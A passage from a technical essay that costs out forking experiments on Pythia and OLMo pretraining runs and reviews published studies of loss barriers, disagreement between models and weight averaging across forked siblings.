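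Converting operations into hours requires an assumption about hardware speed. An Nvidia A100, the GPU used to train Pythia, can perform at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilization, meaning that training achieves 40% of that peak, Pythia-160M would need about 640 A100-hours. Biderman and colleagues report 1,030, which implies a utilization of 25%. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), which retrained several Pythia sizes, gives about 530, 1,140 and 2,730 A100-hours for 70M, 160M and 410M. These are 4% to 11% above the original Pythia figures, so they probably describe one full-length run per size.

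*Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) gives the prices at one rental marketplace, Massed Compute, on 8 October 2026. An A100 cost $1.35 or $1.38 an hour, depending on the version, and the newer H100 cost $2.73. The table uses the $1.38 rate and the reported hours.

| Pythia size | Operations for 300B tokens | A100-hours at 40% utilization | A100-hours reported | Implied utilization | Rent for reported hours |
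|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 56 | none | – | – |
| 31M | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ | 124 | none | – | – |
| 70M | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 280 | 510 | 22% | $700 |
| 160M | 2.9 × 10²⁰ | 640 | 1,030 | 25% | $1,400 |
| 410M | 7.4 × 10²⁰ | 1,640 | 2,540 | 26% | $3,500 |
| 1B | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 4,010 | 4,830 | 33% | $6,700 |
| 1.4B | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 5,610 | 7,120 | 32% | $9,800 |
| 2.8B | 5.0 × 10²¹ | 11,200 | 14,240 | 32% | $19,700 |
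| 6.9B | 1.2 × 10²² | 27,600 | 33,500 | 33% | $46,200 |
| 12B | 2.2 × 10²² | 48,100 | 72,300 | 27% | $99,800 |

The smallest models use the hardware least efficiently because their matrices are too small to keep a GPU busy. If the 14M and 31M models reached 20% utilization, they would take about 110 and 250 hours.

Renting H100s may be cheaper than renting A100s. An H100 has about 3.2 times the peak speed of an A100 and cost twice as much on Mills's list, so it costs less per operation unless its utilization falls below about 62% of the A100's, which could happen with a very small model. Prices also vary between sellers. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a median advertised rate of $3.53 in mid-October, 29% above the $2.74 paid according to a transaction index. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*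 (2026) reports that H100 rents rose again in the last week of November. It puts the newer B200 at $9.52 an hour, about 3.5 times the October H100 price for roughly 2.3 times the speed, so the B200 would be a poor choice for this experiment.

OLMo runs cost far more than Pythia runs of similar size because OLMo models are trained on many more tokens. The figures below are calculated from the formula at 40% utilization, with H100s at $2.73 an hour. The token count for the original OLMo-7B comes from the latest checkpoint listed in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024).

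| Model | Tokens | Operations | A100-hours | H100-hours | Rent on H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 4T | 2.4 × 10²² | 53,000 | 17,000 | $46,000 |
| OLMo 7B | 2.4T | 1.0 × 10²³ | 224,000 | 71,000 | $193,000 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4T | 1.7 × 10²³ | 374,000 | 118,000 | $322,000 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6T | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2,560,000 | 809,000 | $2.2 million |

A full run of the 1B OLMo 2 model takes more operations than one of Pythia-12B. A 1B DataDecide model trains on only 100 billion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a Pythia-410M run. This helps explain how Chang and colleagues could pretrain a 1B model four more times for their study of reruns.

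### Ten real runs at 7B

*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), by Madaan, Singh and colleagues, provides a reference for the cost of repeated runs at 7B. They trained ten models with the Llama 2 7B architecture to measure how much benchmark scores vary by chance. Each run used 256 A100s for 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds each, or about 15,300 A100-hours. The ten runs took about 153,000 A100-hours, which would cost $211,000 at the price above.

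Each run covered 210 billion tokens, so the formula gives 8.8 × 10²¹ operations, which implies a utilization of about 51%. Per token, these runs took about a third fewer GPU-hours than Pythia-6.9B. Well-tuned software could therefore bring the GPU-hours for large models below the Pythia figures.

These runs can't replace a forking experiment, because the ten models started from different weights and were trained on the same data in the same order.

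### The cost of a fork

Suppose a parent has completed a fraction f of its training at the fork point. Its developers have already paid for that part. Each sibling still has (1 − f)D tokens to read, so S siblings trained to the end cost

S(1 − f)C

Each sibling forked from a Pythia model at step 2,000 takes 98.6% of the compute of a full run. This falls to 80% at step 28,600 and 23% at step 110,000. The earliest forks, which are the most likely to show a barrier, therefore need the most compute.

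Biderman and colleagues forked late in their gender-bias experiment, which kept the cost low. They resumed models of four sizes, up to 6.9B parameters, for the last 21 billion tokens of training, and also resumed the 1.4B model for the last 63 billion. At the reported speeds, the 6.9B continuation took about 2,300 A100-hours, or $3,200 at current prices. A 6.9B run forked at step 2,000 and trained to the end would cost 14 times as much.

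If no suitable public parent exists, the experimenter also has to train the shared part, which takes fC of compute. A pair of siblings then takes (2 − f)C in total, compared with 2C for an independent pair, so forking early saves almost nothing. With public checkpoints, someone else has already trained the parent, and often the independent pairs too. For example, the 27 extra runs that van der Wal and colleagues trained at 70M, 160M and 410M would have taken about 36,700 A100-hours, based on the Pythia timings. They stopped at 410M because of limited compute.

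### Using the released model as a sibling

The released final model is already one continuation of the checkpoint, so an experimenter can train just one new copy to the end on a different data order and compare the two. If a full training run costs C and the fork occurs a fraction f of the way through, this comparison costs (1 − f)C, half as much as training two new copies. For Pythia-6.9B forked at step 2,000, that reduces the compute rental cost from about $91,000 to $46,000.

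As with the parent's intermediate checkpoints, this only works if the new sibling follows the parent's schedule, with no added cooldown. It must also train on the same remaining text.

The new sibling differs from the released model in more than data order, which weakens the comparison. It ran on different hardware, probably with different software, and started from a restored state that may be slightly incomplete. The reruns by Chang and colleagues ended almost as far from the released model as models with other seeds did, so these differences can matter.

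The control reruns training from the same fork point with the parent's data order, on the new hardware and software. If the rerun has no barrier with the released model but the reordered sibling does, the new data order probably caused the barrier. If both have a barrier, the restored state or the new hardware could be responsible. The rerun and the reordered sibling can then be compared with each other as an ordinary pair, since both started from the same files and trained on the same system.

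The control rerun adds another (1 − f)C, which cancels the saving at that fork. A good strategy is therefore to train the reordered sibling first and run the control only if a barrier appears between the sibling and the released model. If there is no barrier, the new order, new hardware and imperfect restoration together were not enough to produce one, so the control is unnecessary.

### Three designs

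The table shows the cost of three possible experiments, each with siblings trained either to the end of the schedule or for 6,000 steps including a cooldown. The costs are based on the reported Pythia hours and the $1.38 rate, and exclude storage, evaluation and failed runs.

| Design | New siblings | Trained to the end | 6,000 steps each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse grid at 160M: one parent, four forks, three siblings per fork | 12 | 11,400 A100-hours, $15,800 | 520 A100-hours, $720 |
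| Bisection at 410M: three parents, nine forks each, three siblings per fork | 81 | 187,000 A100-hours, $259,000 | 8,600 A100-hours, $11,900 |
| One pair at 6.9B: one fork at step 2,000 | 2 | 66,100 A100-hours, $91,200 | 2,800 A100-hours, $3,900 |

The 160M grid uses the first four forks from the worked example. With short horizons, one server with eight A100s would finish it in under three days, which is feasible for a student project. The results would show roughly where in training to look for the point of commitment, though only for one parent run.

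The 410M design starts with the same four forks, then adds up to five more for each parent to narrow the interval. On an eight-GPU server, it would take about six weeks with short horizons and more than two and a half years with full-length siblings. PolyPythias provides the parents. Training three new ones would add 7,620 A100-hours, nearly as much as the short-horizon search.

A single pair of 6.9B runs forked at step 2,000 isn't enough to locate the commitment step. If there is a loss barrier between them, commitment probably comes after step 2,000 for this run, but the absence of a barrier is only weak evidence that the run has already committed. The pair is most useful for checking a prediction from smaller models, and it requires usable optimizer files for that step.

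The control treatments add to these costs. At each of two fork points, an experimenter might train a hardware pair, one exact copy with two perturbed versions, and a new-text pair. These 14 extra siblings are more than the 160M grid contains, and at 160M they would add about 600 A100-hours, or $830.

All of these experiments can run on fewer GPUs than the original training used. Pythia-160M was trained on 32 A100s, but *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a study of pretraining with academic hardware, lists settings for training it on one. The GPU processes 32 sequences at a time and sums the gradients from 32 such groups before updating the weights, so each step still uses Pythia's full batch of 1,024. The study also lists settings that fit the 1B model on one A100 and the 410M model on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Using fewer GPUs takes longer but reduces communication between them, which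 may lower the total GPU-hours.

### Storage and evaluation

A resumable checkpoint needs about 12 bytes per parameter, four for the weight and eight for Adam's two running averages. That is 1.9 GB at 160M, 4.9 GB at 410M and 83 GB at 6.9B. Saving every sibling in the table before and after its cooldown would take about 46 GB for the 160M grid, 800 GB for the 410M search and 330 GB for the 6.9B pair. At two bytes per token, the full 300 billion tokens of training text take up another 600 GB, although a single 6,000-step horizon needs only 25 GB. Cloud storage typically costs tens of dollars per terabyte per month, so this is a small expense unless the files are kept for years.

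Measuring a barrier also takes little compute. Evaluating a batch needs only the forward pass, which takes about a third of the arithmetic of a training step. Evaluating eleven mixtures on 1,024 sequences each takes about as much compute as four training steps, whatever the size of the model. Measuring three pairs before and after a cooldown takes the equivalent of about 22 steps, while training the three siblings takes 18,000. Even if the evaluation uses ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which can be up to 16 times slower on an A100, it adds only about 2% to the training time.

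Measuring all 21 pairs of existing step-0 siblings at 160M is by far the cheapest informative option. It would take less than one A100-hour in 16-bit arithmetic, or around nine A100-hours (about $12) in 32-bit.

Madaan and colleagues needed eight GPUs for an average of 3.5 hours, or 28 GPU-hours, to evaluate a model on 13 benchmarks. Repeating this for 11 mixtures between two 7B siblings would take about 310 GPU-hours, more than a fifth of the GPU-hours needed to train one 6.9B sibling for 6,000 steps. It makes more sense to measure loss for every mixture and run benchmarks only on the endpoints and the midpoint.

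### Where to save, and what each saving gives up

Training siblings for only a short period after the fork saves the most money. A 6,000-step sibling costs about 4% of a full Pythia run, wherever the fork falls, and its cost doesn't depend on how many tokens the parent's full run uses. A pair of OLMo 2 32B siblings trained for 12.6 billion tokens would cost about $9,300 on H100s, while a full-length pair forked early would cost over $4 million. But 12.6 billion tokens is only 0.2% of that model's training, so the experiment could easily miss barriers that grow slowly.

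Saving each sibling's state just before the cooldown reduces the training needed to test a longer horizon. To extend the constant-rate stage from 4,000 to 8,000 steps, the experimenter resumes from the saved state, trains for 4,000 more steps and repeats the 2,000-step cooldown. This takes 6,000 steps per sibling instead of the 10,000 needed to start again.

Training a new parent on fewer tokens and letting its siblings run to the end would also shorten the experiment. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* used budgets of 20, 60 and 300 billion tokens. At 160M, a 20-billion-token run takes about 69 A100-hours, so a parent and 12 full-length siblings would take at most 900 A100-hours and cost about $1,200. The same design at 60 billion tokens would cost up to $3,700. Comparing the two would help show whether commitment depends on the share of training completed, in which case it should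 come after about three times as many steps in the longer run, or on the number of steps, in which case it should come at the same step in both. This approach doesn't use the public parent, and its results apply to short runs with their own learning-rate schedules.

Bisection uses about a twentieth of the compute needed to fork every Pythia checkpoint, but it leaves most of the barrier curve unmeasured. It also takes more rounds because each result determines the next fork, while a grid can run all at once on a large cluster. The delay is modest for one parent at 160M, because an eight-GPU server can train three short-horizon siblings in about 16 hours.

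Training siblings one at a time gives a smaller saving. If the first two have a clear barrier between them, a third cannot change the decision. In the worked example, four of the ten forks had a barrier, so stopping after two siblings at each of those forks would save 4 of the 30 siblings, but the estimates of barrier height there would be less precise.

Extrapolating from small models to large ones would save the most compute at the largest sizes, since one Pythia-6.9B run takes as much compute as 33 runs at 160M. Some features of training carry over between sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues tracked how much linguistic information models' representations contained, how efficiently they encoded it and how fast they changed. The curves were very similar from 14M to 410M, with average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. They also used patterns of weight statistics learned from smaller models to explain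 differences in final accuracy between the ten 410M runs. Patterns from 31M, 70M and 160M accounted for 96% to 97% of the variance, but those from 14M accounted for only 18%.

The second result is weaker than it looks because there were only ten runs, and much of what the patterns explained was the difference between the two that failed badly and the rest. The timing of changes also did not transfer well between model sizes. The first change of state in the weight statistics came between steps 5,000 and 7,000 at the three sizes below 160M, at about step 2,000 at 160M, and at about step 18,000 at 410M, where it varied widely between seeds. If the commitment step varied as irregularly, a trend fitted to small models would predict it poorly for a 7B model.

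Disagreement between independent models changes more smoothly with size. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured ensemble spread, the average loss of several models minus the loss of their pooled prediction. In Pythia, it fell by about 27% for each tenfold increase in size. But models with similar predictions can still have a high loss barrier between them. Any trend in Pythia's commitment step could also reflect the larger models' lower learning rates as well as their size.

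The safest way to use extrapolation is to test its prediction. An experimenter could estimate the commitment interval at 70M, 160M and 410M, predict the interval for Pythia-1B, and fork the 1B model only at the two ends of the predicted interval. Pythia-1B has public optimizer state at every checkpoint, so it can be forked at either end. Training six siblings for 6,000 steps would take about 1,200 A100-hours, or $1,700. The prediction passes the test if the early fork has a barrier and the late one does not. If both forks have a barrier or neither does, the prediction is wrong, and finding the correct interval would require a new search at 1B.

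## What have forked language model runs shown so far?

Researchers have tried each part of the forking test on language models, but apparently never all of it in one experiment. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues forked small models at four points, gave the siblings a new data order, and compared their predictions without measuring loss barriers. *Learned, Then Lost* measured the loss barrier between siblings, but only at one fork point and after changing one training sequence. As of December 2026, its measurement appears to be the only published one of a loss barrier between siblings in language model pretraining.

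Two other studies forked larger models and trained the copies on different kinds of text. *Diffract* (Borodin, Krylova and colleagues, 2026) averaged the copies' weights and scored the averages on benchmarks. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) tested how the copies responded to the same later training.

| Study | Models | Fork | What differed | Training after the fork | Measure |
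|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learned, Then Lost* | GPT-2, 124M | 2.1% of the run | one sequence in one batch | to the end | loss barrier |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | byte-level, 0.8M–170M | 0.5%, 2.5%, 12.5% and 62.5% of the run | order of the remaining text | to the end, with a cooldown | disagreement between predictions, weight correlation |
| Borodin and colleagues | OLMo 2, 1B–13B | after 20B to 5T tokens | subject of the text | 10B or 20B tokens, learning rate falling to zero | benchmark scores of averaged models |
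| Lu and colleagues | OLMo 2 1B, Pythia-1B | after 49B, 504B and 4T tokens (Pythia: 50B) | source of the text | 500M tokens in the main test, then fine-tuning | refusal of harmful requests |

### A barrier after one changed sequence

*Learned, Then Lost* reports 32 training runs of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Each run lasted 9,536 steps and covered 2.5 billion tokens of web text. For each of eight seeds, the researchers trained four versions of a run, which stayed bit-identical until step 200, when the learning rate first reached its peak. At that step, the researchers replaced one of the 256 sequences in the batch in three of the versions. Each replacement contained a different 194-token passage: a true account of a drummer who briefly stood in with the Beatles, an invented account of a pianist, or random characters. The fourth version, the twin, kept the original sequence. After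 that step, all four trained on the same batches in the same order with deterministic arithmetic.

The replacement changed the batch's gradient by only 2.2% to 2.5%, yet all 24 altered runs ended with a barrier between them and their twins. These barriers averaged 0.148 nats per token and ranged from 0.115 to 0.189. Between twins with different seeds, the barrier averaged 4.93 nats, about 33 times as high. The measurements look reliable because the researchers evaluated 21 points on each line, and repeating eight of the measurements with four times as much held-out text changed the barriers by at most 1.3%.

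The researchers conclude that the replacement moved the models within their basin. Whether that is right depends on the threshold. A barrier of 0.148 nats raises perplexity by 16% and is more than seven times the 0.02 nats suggested above for Pythia-160M. By that standard, none of the 24 pairs shares a basin, and these runs had not committed by step 200. But the barrier is only 3% as high as the one between seeds, so the siblings separated far less than independent runs do.

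A new data order would probably have produced a higher barrier than one changed sequence. In the ResNet-20 experiments described earlier, one disturbance the size of a single step's noise led to smaller barriers than fresh noise at every later step. If the same is true of GPT-2, these runs committed after step 200 at any threshold below about 0.11 nats. It is hard to say what this implies for Pythia, because step 200 corresponds to about Pythia step 3,000 by fraction of the run completed (2.1%) but only step 25 by number of training tokens (52 million).

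The siblings shared their initial weights and the first 200 steps of training. The study includes no pair forked at step 0, so it cannot show which of these kept the barrier low. In ResNet-20, changing one weight at initialization was enough to produce a large barrier, so the 200 shared steps may have mattered a lot. Alternatively, GPT-2 could be more stable than ResNet-20 from the start. The mislabelled Pythia-160M runs, which are in effect siblings forked at step 0, would help distinguish these explanations.

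The content of the passage had no detectable effect on the barrier. The average barrier was 0.153 nats for the invented account, 0.146 for the true one and 0.145 for random characters. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.032 nats between the two accounts. The models did learn the passages at first. Fifty steps later, a model that had seen one of the accounts predicted it about 0.04 nats per token better than a model that had seen the other. By the end of training, the researchers could no longer detect this advantage. The barrier therefore seems to depend on how strongly training amplified a small difference, whatever that difference was.

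Most of that amplification happened between steps 299 and 5,049. The distance between an altered run and its twin, as a share of the distance between different seeds, was 0.4% at step 249, 2.5% at step 299, 41% at step 5,049 and 44% at the end. A comparison after 100 steps would have missed nearly all of the separation, while one made halfway through the run would have caught most of it. The separation was hard to see in the training losses, which differed by about 0.01 nats around step 300 and by only about 0.0015 at the last step. The researchers did not report barriers at the intermediate steps, but they kept those checkpoints and could still measure the barriers.

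An experimenter could use the same setup to look for the commitment step by forking the eight twins at steps 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. Each sibling would train on a new order of the remaining text and then be compared with the twin it came from. Including the steps needed to recreate the checkpoints, this would take about as much compute as 29 full runs, slightly less than the original study. Each full run took just under ten hours.

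Barriers between public models cannot replace such an experiment, because those models usually share no training. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* describes its language models as independently trained, so its results should be grouped with the 4.93-nat barrier between seeds. The low barrier it reports for Pythia is therefore surprising. One possible explanation to rule out is that the files are nearly the same. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues had to exclude a pair of standard and deduplicated Pythia models because their weights were almost identical.

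### How disagreement falls as the fork moves later

The late-branching experiments by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues are closer to the full test in one respect, because the researchers forked each parent run at four points and gave every sibling a new data order. Their models predict educational web text one byte at a time. At each of six model sizes, they trained one parent, one independent run and one sibling from each fork point, then compared every sibling with its parent.

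They measured disagreement by ensemble spread, the reduction in loss from pooling the two models' predictions, which is zero when the models agree exactly. To pool two predictions, they averaged the log probabilities and rescaled so the probabilities summed to 1. For example, suppose only two bytes are possible, and one model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while the other gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The pooled prediction is 0.5 for each. Whichever byte comes next, the models' average loss is 0.916 nats and the pooled loss is 0.693, so the spread is 0.223.

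Dividing the siblings' spread by that of the independent pair gives the share of disagreement that remains despite the shared training. On recent web text, the share that the siblings lost roughly follows

share lost ≈ 0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

where b is the amount of training before the fork and T is the total. For a fork 10% of the way through, 0.1^0.445 is 0.359, so siblings lose 0.857 × 0.359, or about 31%, of the disagreement between independent runs. For forks at 3% and 50%, the formula gives losses of 18% and 63%.

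Held-out text from the training source gave nearly the same curve, with constants 0.846 and 0.467. The table compares that curve with the measurements on the same text.

| Fork, share of training | Disagreement kept, range across six sizes | Disagreement kept, fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90–104% | 93% |
| 2.5% | 83–97% | 85% |
| 12.5% | 66–72% | 68% |
| 62.5% | 25–38% | 32% |

The 104% value comes from the smallest model, whose earliest sibling disagreed with its parent slightly more than the independent run did. With only one pair per measurement, differences of a few percentage points could easily be due to chance. The researchers left the smallest model out of the fit because its loss of disagreement is negative and so has no logarithm.

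Early in training, changing the data order alone can produce almost as much disagreement as changing both the data order and the initialization. Changing only the initialization can have a similar effect. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that runs differing in both had only about 4% more spread than runs differing only in initialization, so the two effects don't simply add up.

The formula is wrong for siblings that share all of their training. It predicts a loss of 86%, but identical models have no disagreement, so the true loss is 100%. The researchers did not test the formula on siblings that share only their initial weights. Their checks at intermediate points suggested that the fork point and the total length of training matter separately, not just through their ratio, so a fork 3% of the way through a much longer run may behave differently.

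Model size matters too, at least for late forks. Siblings forked at 62.5% disagreed 25% as much as the independent pair at 2.7 million parameters, but 38% as much at 170 million. Over that range, disagreement fell by 44% between independent runs but by only 13% between these siblings. If the trend continues, the formula will overestimate how much forking late reduces disagreement in a model with billions of parameters. But each size had only one parent, so the trend could partly reflect differences between individual runs.

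Siblings that forked later ended with weights more like their parent's. Across the six sizes, the correlation between the final weights of sibling and parent was 0.37 to 0.58 for forks at 0.5%, and 0.94 to 0.97 for forks at 62.5%. Embeddings, output layers and normalization weights account for much of the similarity in the early forks. Without them, the ranges were 0.15 to 0.22 and 0.92 to 0.96. Two weight vectors of equal length, with averages near zero and a correlation of r, are √(1 − r) times as far apart as unrelated vectors. By that estimate, with the same weights excluded, the early siblings ended about 90% as far from their parents as unrelated models would be, and the late ones 19% to 29%.

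Two further experiments forked the models 62.5% of the way through training. In the first, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded the sibling for disagreeing with its parent. Disagreement rose to between 2.3 and 2.7 times its usual level but was still below that of independent runs. The average loss of the two models also rose, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the benefit of the added disagreement to their pooled prediction. So by then it may be hard to reach a very different solution that is equally good, though another method of encouraging disagreement might do better.

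The second used LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small additions to its weight matrices. Pairs of LoRA models disagreed only 9% to 18% as much as independent runs, and less than half as much as ordinary siblings from the same fork. Training siblings with LoRA would take fewer resources, but it is a poor substitute for continuing the whole model because it restricts how far the copies can diverge. The LoRA runs also used a different optimizer setup, which may explain part of the gap.

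### What a gradual curve means for a commitment step

None of the four fork points stands out in these results. The fitted curve has no special point either, because doubling the shared training multiplies the lost share by 2^0.445, or about 1.36, wherever the fork lies. If commitment meant that later randomness stopped affecting a model's predictions, these models had not committed even at 62.5%, where siblings still showed about a third of the usual disagreement. The experiment could also have missed a sudden change, because it had only four fork points and half of the run lies between the last two.

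The loss barrier could change suddenly even if disagreement changes smoothly. In the image experiments by Frankle and colleagues, the barrier disappeared while disagreement between unpruned siblings barely changed. The disagreement curve is also an average over half a million bytes of text, so individual skills could settle abruptly at different times without producing a visible step in the curve.

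The GPT-2 results suggest that in language models, too, the barrier may fall much earlier than disagreement. Byte-level siblings forked at 2.5% kept at least 83% of the disagreement between independent runs. If the GPT-2 barrier had shrunk only as much as the formula predicts for disagreement, siblings forked at 2.1% would have had a barrier of about 4.2 nats, but the measured barrier was 0.148 nats. This comparison is rough because the models and optimizers differ. Changing one sequence is also a much weaker treatment than reordering all of the remaining text, and this difference could explain some or all of the gap.

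If the loss barrier between siblings trained on reordered data instead falls as gradually as their disagreement, no single step will separate committed from uncommitted states. The commitment step will then depend mainly on the chosen threshold, as in the worked example for Pythia-160M.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues could find out which picture is right without training more models. They needed the final weights of all 24 parent-sibling pairs to calculate the weight correlations, and every model had already gone through a cooldown. Interpolating between the pairs would give loss barriers at four fork points and six model sizes, with an independent pair for comparison at each size. This coarse version of the full test would show roughly where the barrier falls, but with only one sibling per fork, it would not show how reliably siblings reach the same basin.

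### Averaging models after longer shared training

Earlier work on combining language models also found that shared training helps. In *Branch-Train-Merge* (2022), Li, Gururangan and colleagues trained a seed model, copied it, and trained each copy on a different kind of text. Averaging the models' weights gave poor results without this shared phase. *DiLoCo* (2023) combines copies repeatedly during training instead of once at the end, and this works even when each copy trains on different data. But the repeated averaging keeps bringing the copies back together, so the method's success doesn't show whether they would stay connected if they trained separately for longer.

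Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues produced the final OLMo 2 7B base model by averaging three siblings that differed in data order (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2024). All three started from the checkpoint at the end of the main pretraining stage and trained on the same 50-billion-token mixture while the learning rate fell to zero. The result is evidence that reordered siblings can be averaged after a very late fork. But it does not help to locate the commitment step, because the extra training was only about 1% of the model's total and used a falling learning rate.

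Borodin and colleagues compared weight averages of models that had shared different amounts of training. They trained 1B models with the OLMo 2 architecture from scratch on 20, 100 and 400 billion tokens, and used public OLMo 2 checkpoints trained on 4 trillion tokens at 1B and 7B and on 5 trillion at 13B. They then trained copies of each model further on maths, instructions, code or general text, for 20 billion tokens, or 10 billion at 13B. They mixed the weights of pairs of copies in steps of 10% and tested every mixture.

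They measured benchmark scores, where higher is better, so a drop in score along the line between the two copies' weights corresponds to a rise in loss. They plotted the scores on two benchmarks against each other and compared the averaged models with the chord, the straight line joining the two original copies' scores. Suppose one copy scores 60 in maths and 20 in reading, and the other scores 10 and 50. The midpoint of the chord is 35 on both. An averaged model that scores 40 on both is above the chord, and one that scores 25 on both is below it.

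For pairs that included a maths copy, the averaged models fell below the chord after 20 billion tokens of pretraining and roughly on it after 400 billion. After 4 trillion tokens, they were slightly above it at 1B and clearly above it at 7B. The 13B averages were clearly above it after 5 trillion. (The paper calls curves below the chord concave and those above it convex, the reverse of standard mathematical usage.) Averaging therefore worked better after longer pretraining, and apparently better in larger models too. However, a single model trained on both kinds of text mixed together outperformed the averages at every size and pretraining length the researchers compared.

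This trend fits the idea that longer training makes a run more stable, but it is weaker evidence than forking one run at several points would provide. The models pretrained on 20, 100 and 400 billion tokens came from separate runs, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule. The 400-billion-token run also repeated the same 100-billion-token sample of text, and the longest runs came from the OLMo team. The continuations did all start at the same learning rate, according to the described recipe, so a difference in learning rate at the fork shouldn't explain the trend.

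The continuation also added proportionally much more training to the shorter runs. Twenty billion tokens doubled the training of the first model, but added only 5% for the 400-billion-token model and 0.5% for the 4-trillion-token models. Copies of the first model may simply have moved further apart relative to what they had already learned. Repeating the test with continuations equal to 5% of each parent's training would help separate the effect of a proportionally longer continuation from that of a more stable starting point.

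Kwok and colleagues saw the opposite trend. When they fine-tuned OLMo-1B on school maths, later checkpoints led to higher barriers. They forked one run partway through its schedule, trained both copies on the same task and measured loss, whereas Borodin and colleagues started from runs that had completed their main schedule, trained the copies on different subjects and measured benchmark scores. Any of these differences could explain the opposite results, so there is not yet a general rule for how pretraining length affects whether continued models can be averaged.

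### Similar scores after different final text

Lu and colleagues asked whether the text a model trains on shortly before fine-tuning can have effects that ordinary tests miss. They forked a 1B OLMo 2 model after 49 billion tokens and trained six copies for 500 million tokens each. They trained two copies on differently filtered web text and the others on mathematical text, synthetic educational text, discussions of norms and AI behaviour, or safety text made up of harmful requests with draft answers and critiques. All six then went through the same instruction training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Afterwards, the copies scored within about one percentage point of one another on refusal, instruction following and general ability.

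The differences appeared during the next stage, direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Averaged over three benchmarks, the refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in one of the web-text copies and by 24.0 in the safety-text copy. When the next stage was instead reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task, both copies learned the task about equally well, but the refusal rate fell by 16.9 points in the web-text copy and by 6.1 in the safety-text copy. The safety-text copy also refused more harmless requests, so it had kept a general tendency to refuse rather than better judgment about when to refuse.

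One of their controls changed only the order of the text. Two copies were trained on the same 500 million tokens of web text and the same 500 million tokens of safety text, but in opposite orders. After preference training, the refusal rate fell by an average of 21 points when the safety text had come last, and by 36 points when it had come first. Data order had a large effect here, but swapping two long blocks with different content is a much bigger change than shuffling ordinary training text. The copies may be in the same basin and differ because the most recent text had the strongest influence.

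The study is also weaker evidence about late forks than its emphasis on final data might suggest. The extra text was the last before fine-tuning, but the fork came after 49 billion tokens, only 1.2% of the original 4-trillion-token run. With the same 500 million tokens of extra text, the safety-text copy's advantage fell from 9.1 points at that fork to 3.0 at a fork after 504 billion tokens and about 0.5 at one after 4 trillion. These figures include some test prompts that overlap with the safety text. The 3.0-point advantage had a standard deviation of 4.5 points across three seeds, so it could easily be zero.

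This fading could have happened because the extra text made up a smaller share of all the text the model had read, so it does not show that the later checkpoints were more committed. Reducing the extra text had a similar effect at the early fork, at 49 billion tokens, where 50 million tokens of extra text still produced a clear difference but 5 million produced almost none. The byte-level siblings forked at 62.5% are better evidence that a late fork can still change a model, because they read a large amount of text after the fork and kept a quarter or more of the usual disagreement.

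Lu and colleagues also repeated the main comparison on Pythia-1B, forking the deduplicated version at step 24,000, or about 50 billion tokens. The refusal rate fell by 25.3 points in the web-text copy and by 10.5 in the safety-text copy, but the two copies started from different rates. Step 24,000 is 17% of the way through the Pythia run, which is within the range where the run would commit to a basin if the image results carried over. They did not average any of the copies' weights. Measuring the loss barrier between the web-text and safety-text copies before fine-tuning would show whether models that respond so differently to the same later training can still be in the same basin.

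## What would a loss barrier between siblings establish?

Suppose two siblings forked from a Pythia run at step 2,000 finish with a loss barrier well above the chosen threshold. Then the noise that separated them after the fork was enough to send training to two sets of weights that aren't connected by a straight line of low loss. If the siblings differed only in data order, the parent had not yet committed to a basin with respect to data order at step 2,000.

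This conclusion holds only for the optimizer, learning-rate schedule and training length used in the experiment, and for the text used to measure the loss. A lower learning rate might have prevented the barrier, and longer training might still remove it, as happened with the pruned VGG-16 siblings. The barrier also doesn't show when the difference that separated the siblings arose, which could have been just after the fork or thousands of steps later.

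A loss barrier alone does not establish that the siblings compute different functions, that they sit in isolated minima, or that they will generalize differently to new kinds of text.

### Ruling out false barriers

Before interpreting a barrier, the experimenter should check that ordinary training noise caused it. Three kinds of fault could produce a misleading barrier, and each is fairly easy to control for.

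If a fork starts without Adam's running averages, its first updates are too large and can push the siblings apart. To test for this, the experimenter can train a new pair on identical batches with deterministic settings for the first 200 steps, long enough to rebuild the averages, and only then give each copy its own data order. If the barrier disappears, the optimizer restart probably caused it. The test works best for forks taken after the first few thousand steps of training, because the 200 extra shared steps alone could make a very early fork more stable.

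A loss spike can move one sibling's weights a long way in a few steps. With three siblings, the pattern is easy to recognize because the one that spiked has a barrier with both of the others, which have none between them. Interpolating between checkpoints saved just before the spike shows whether the barrier was already there, and training a replacement sibling on another data order shows whether the barrier returns. A barrier that appears only after a spike still means the finished models cannot be averaged, but it reflects a rare event, so a study should report it separately from barriers between siblings that trained normally.

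Rounding in low-precision arithmetic can damage the interpolated models while leaving both endpoints intact, so checking the endpoints is not enough. Repeating both the mixing and the midpoint evaluation in 32-bit arithmetic controls for this. The control matters most for the smallest Pythia models. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* used 32-bit training to align the 14M and 70M models because bf16 was unstable for them, possibly due to unusually large output values.

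### Do the siblings compute different functions?

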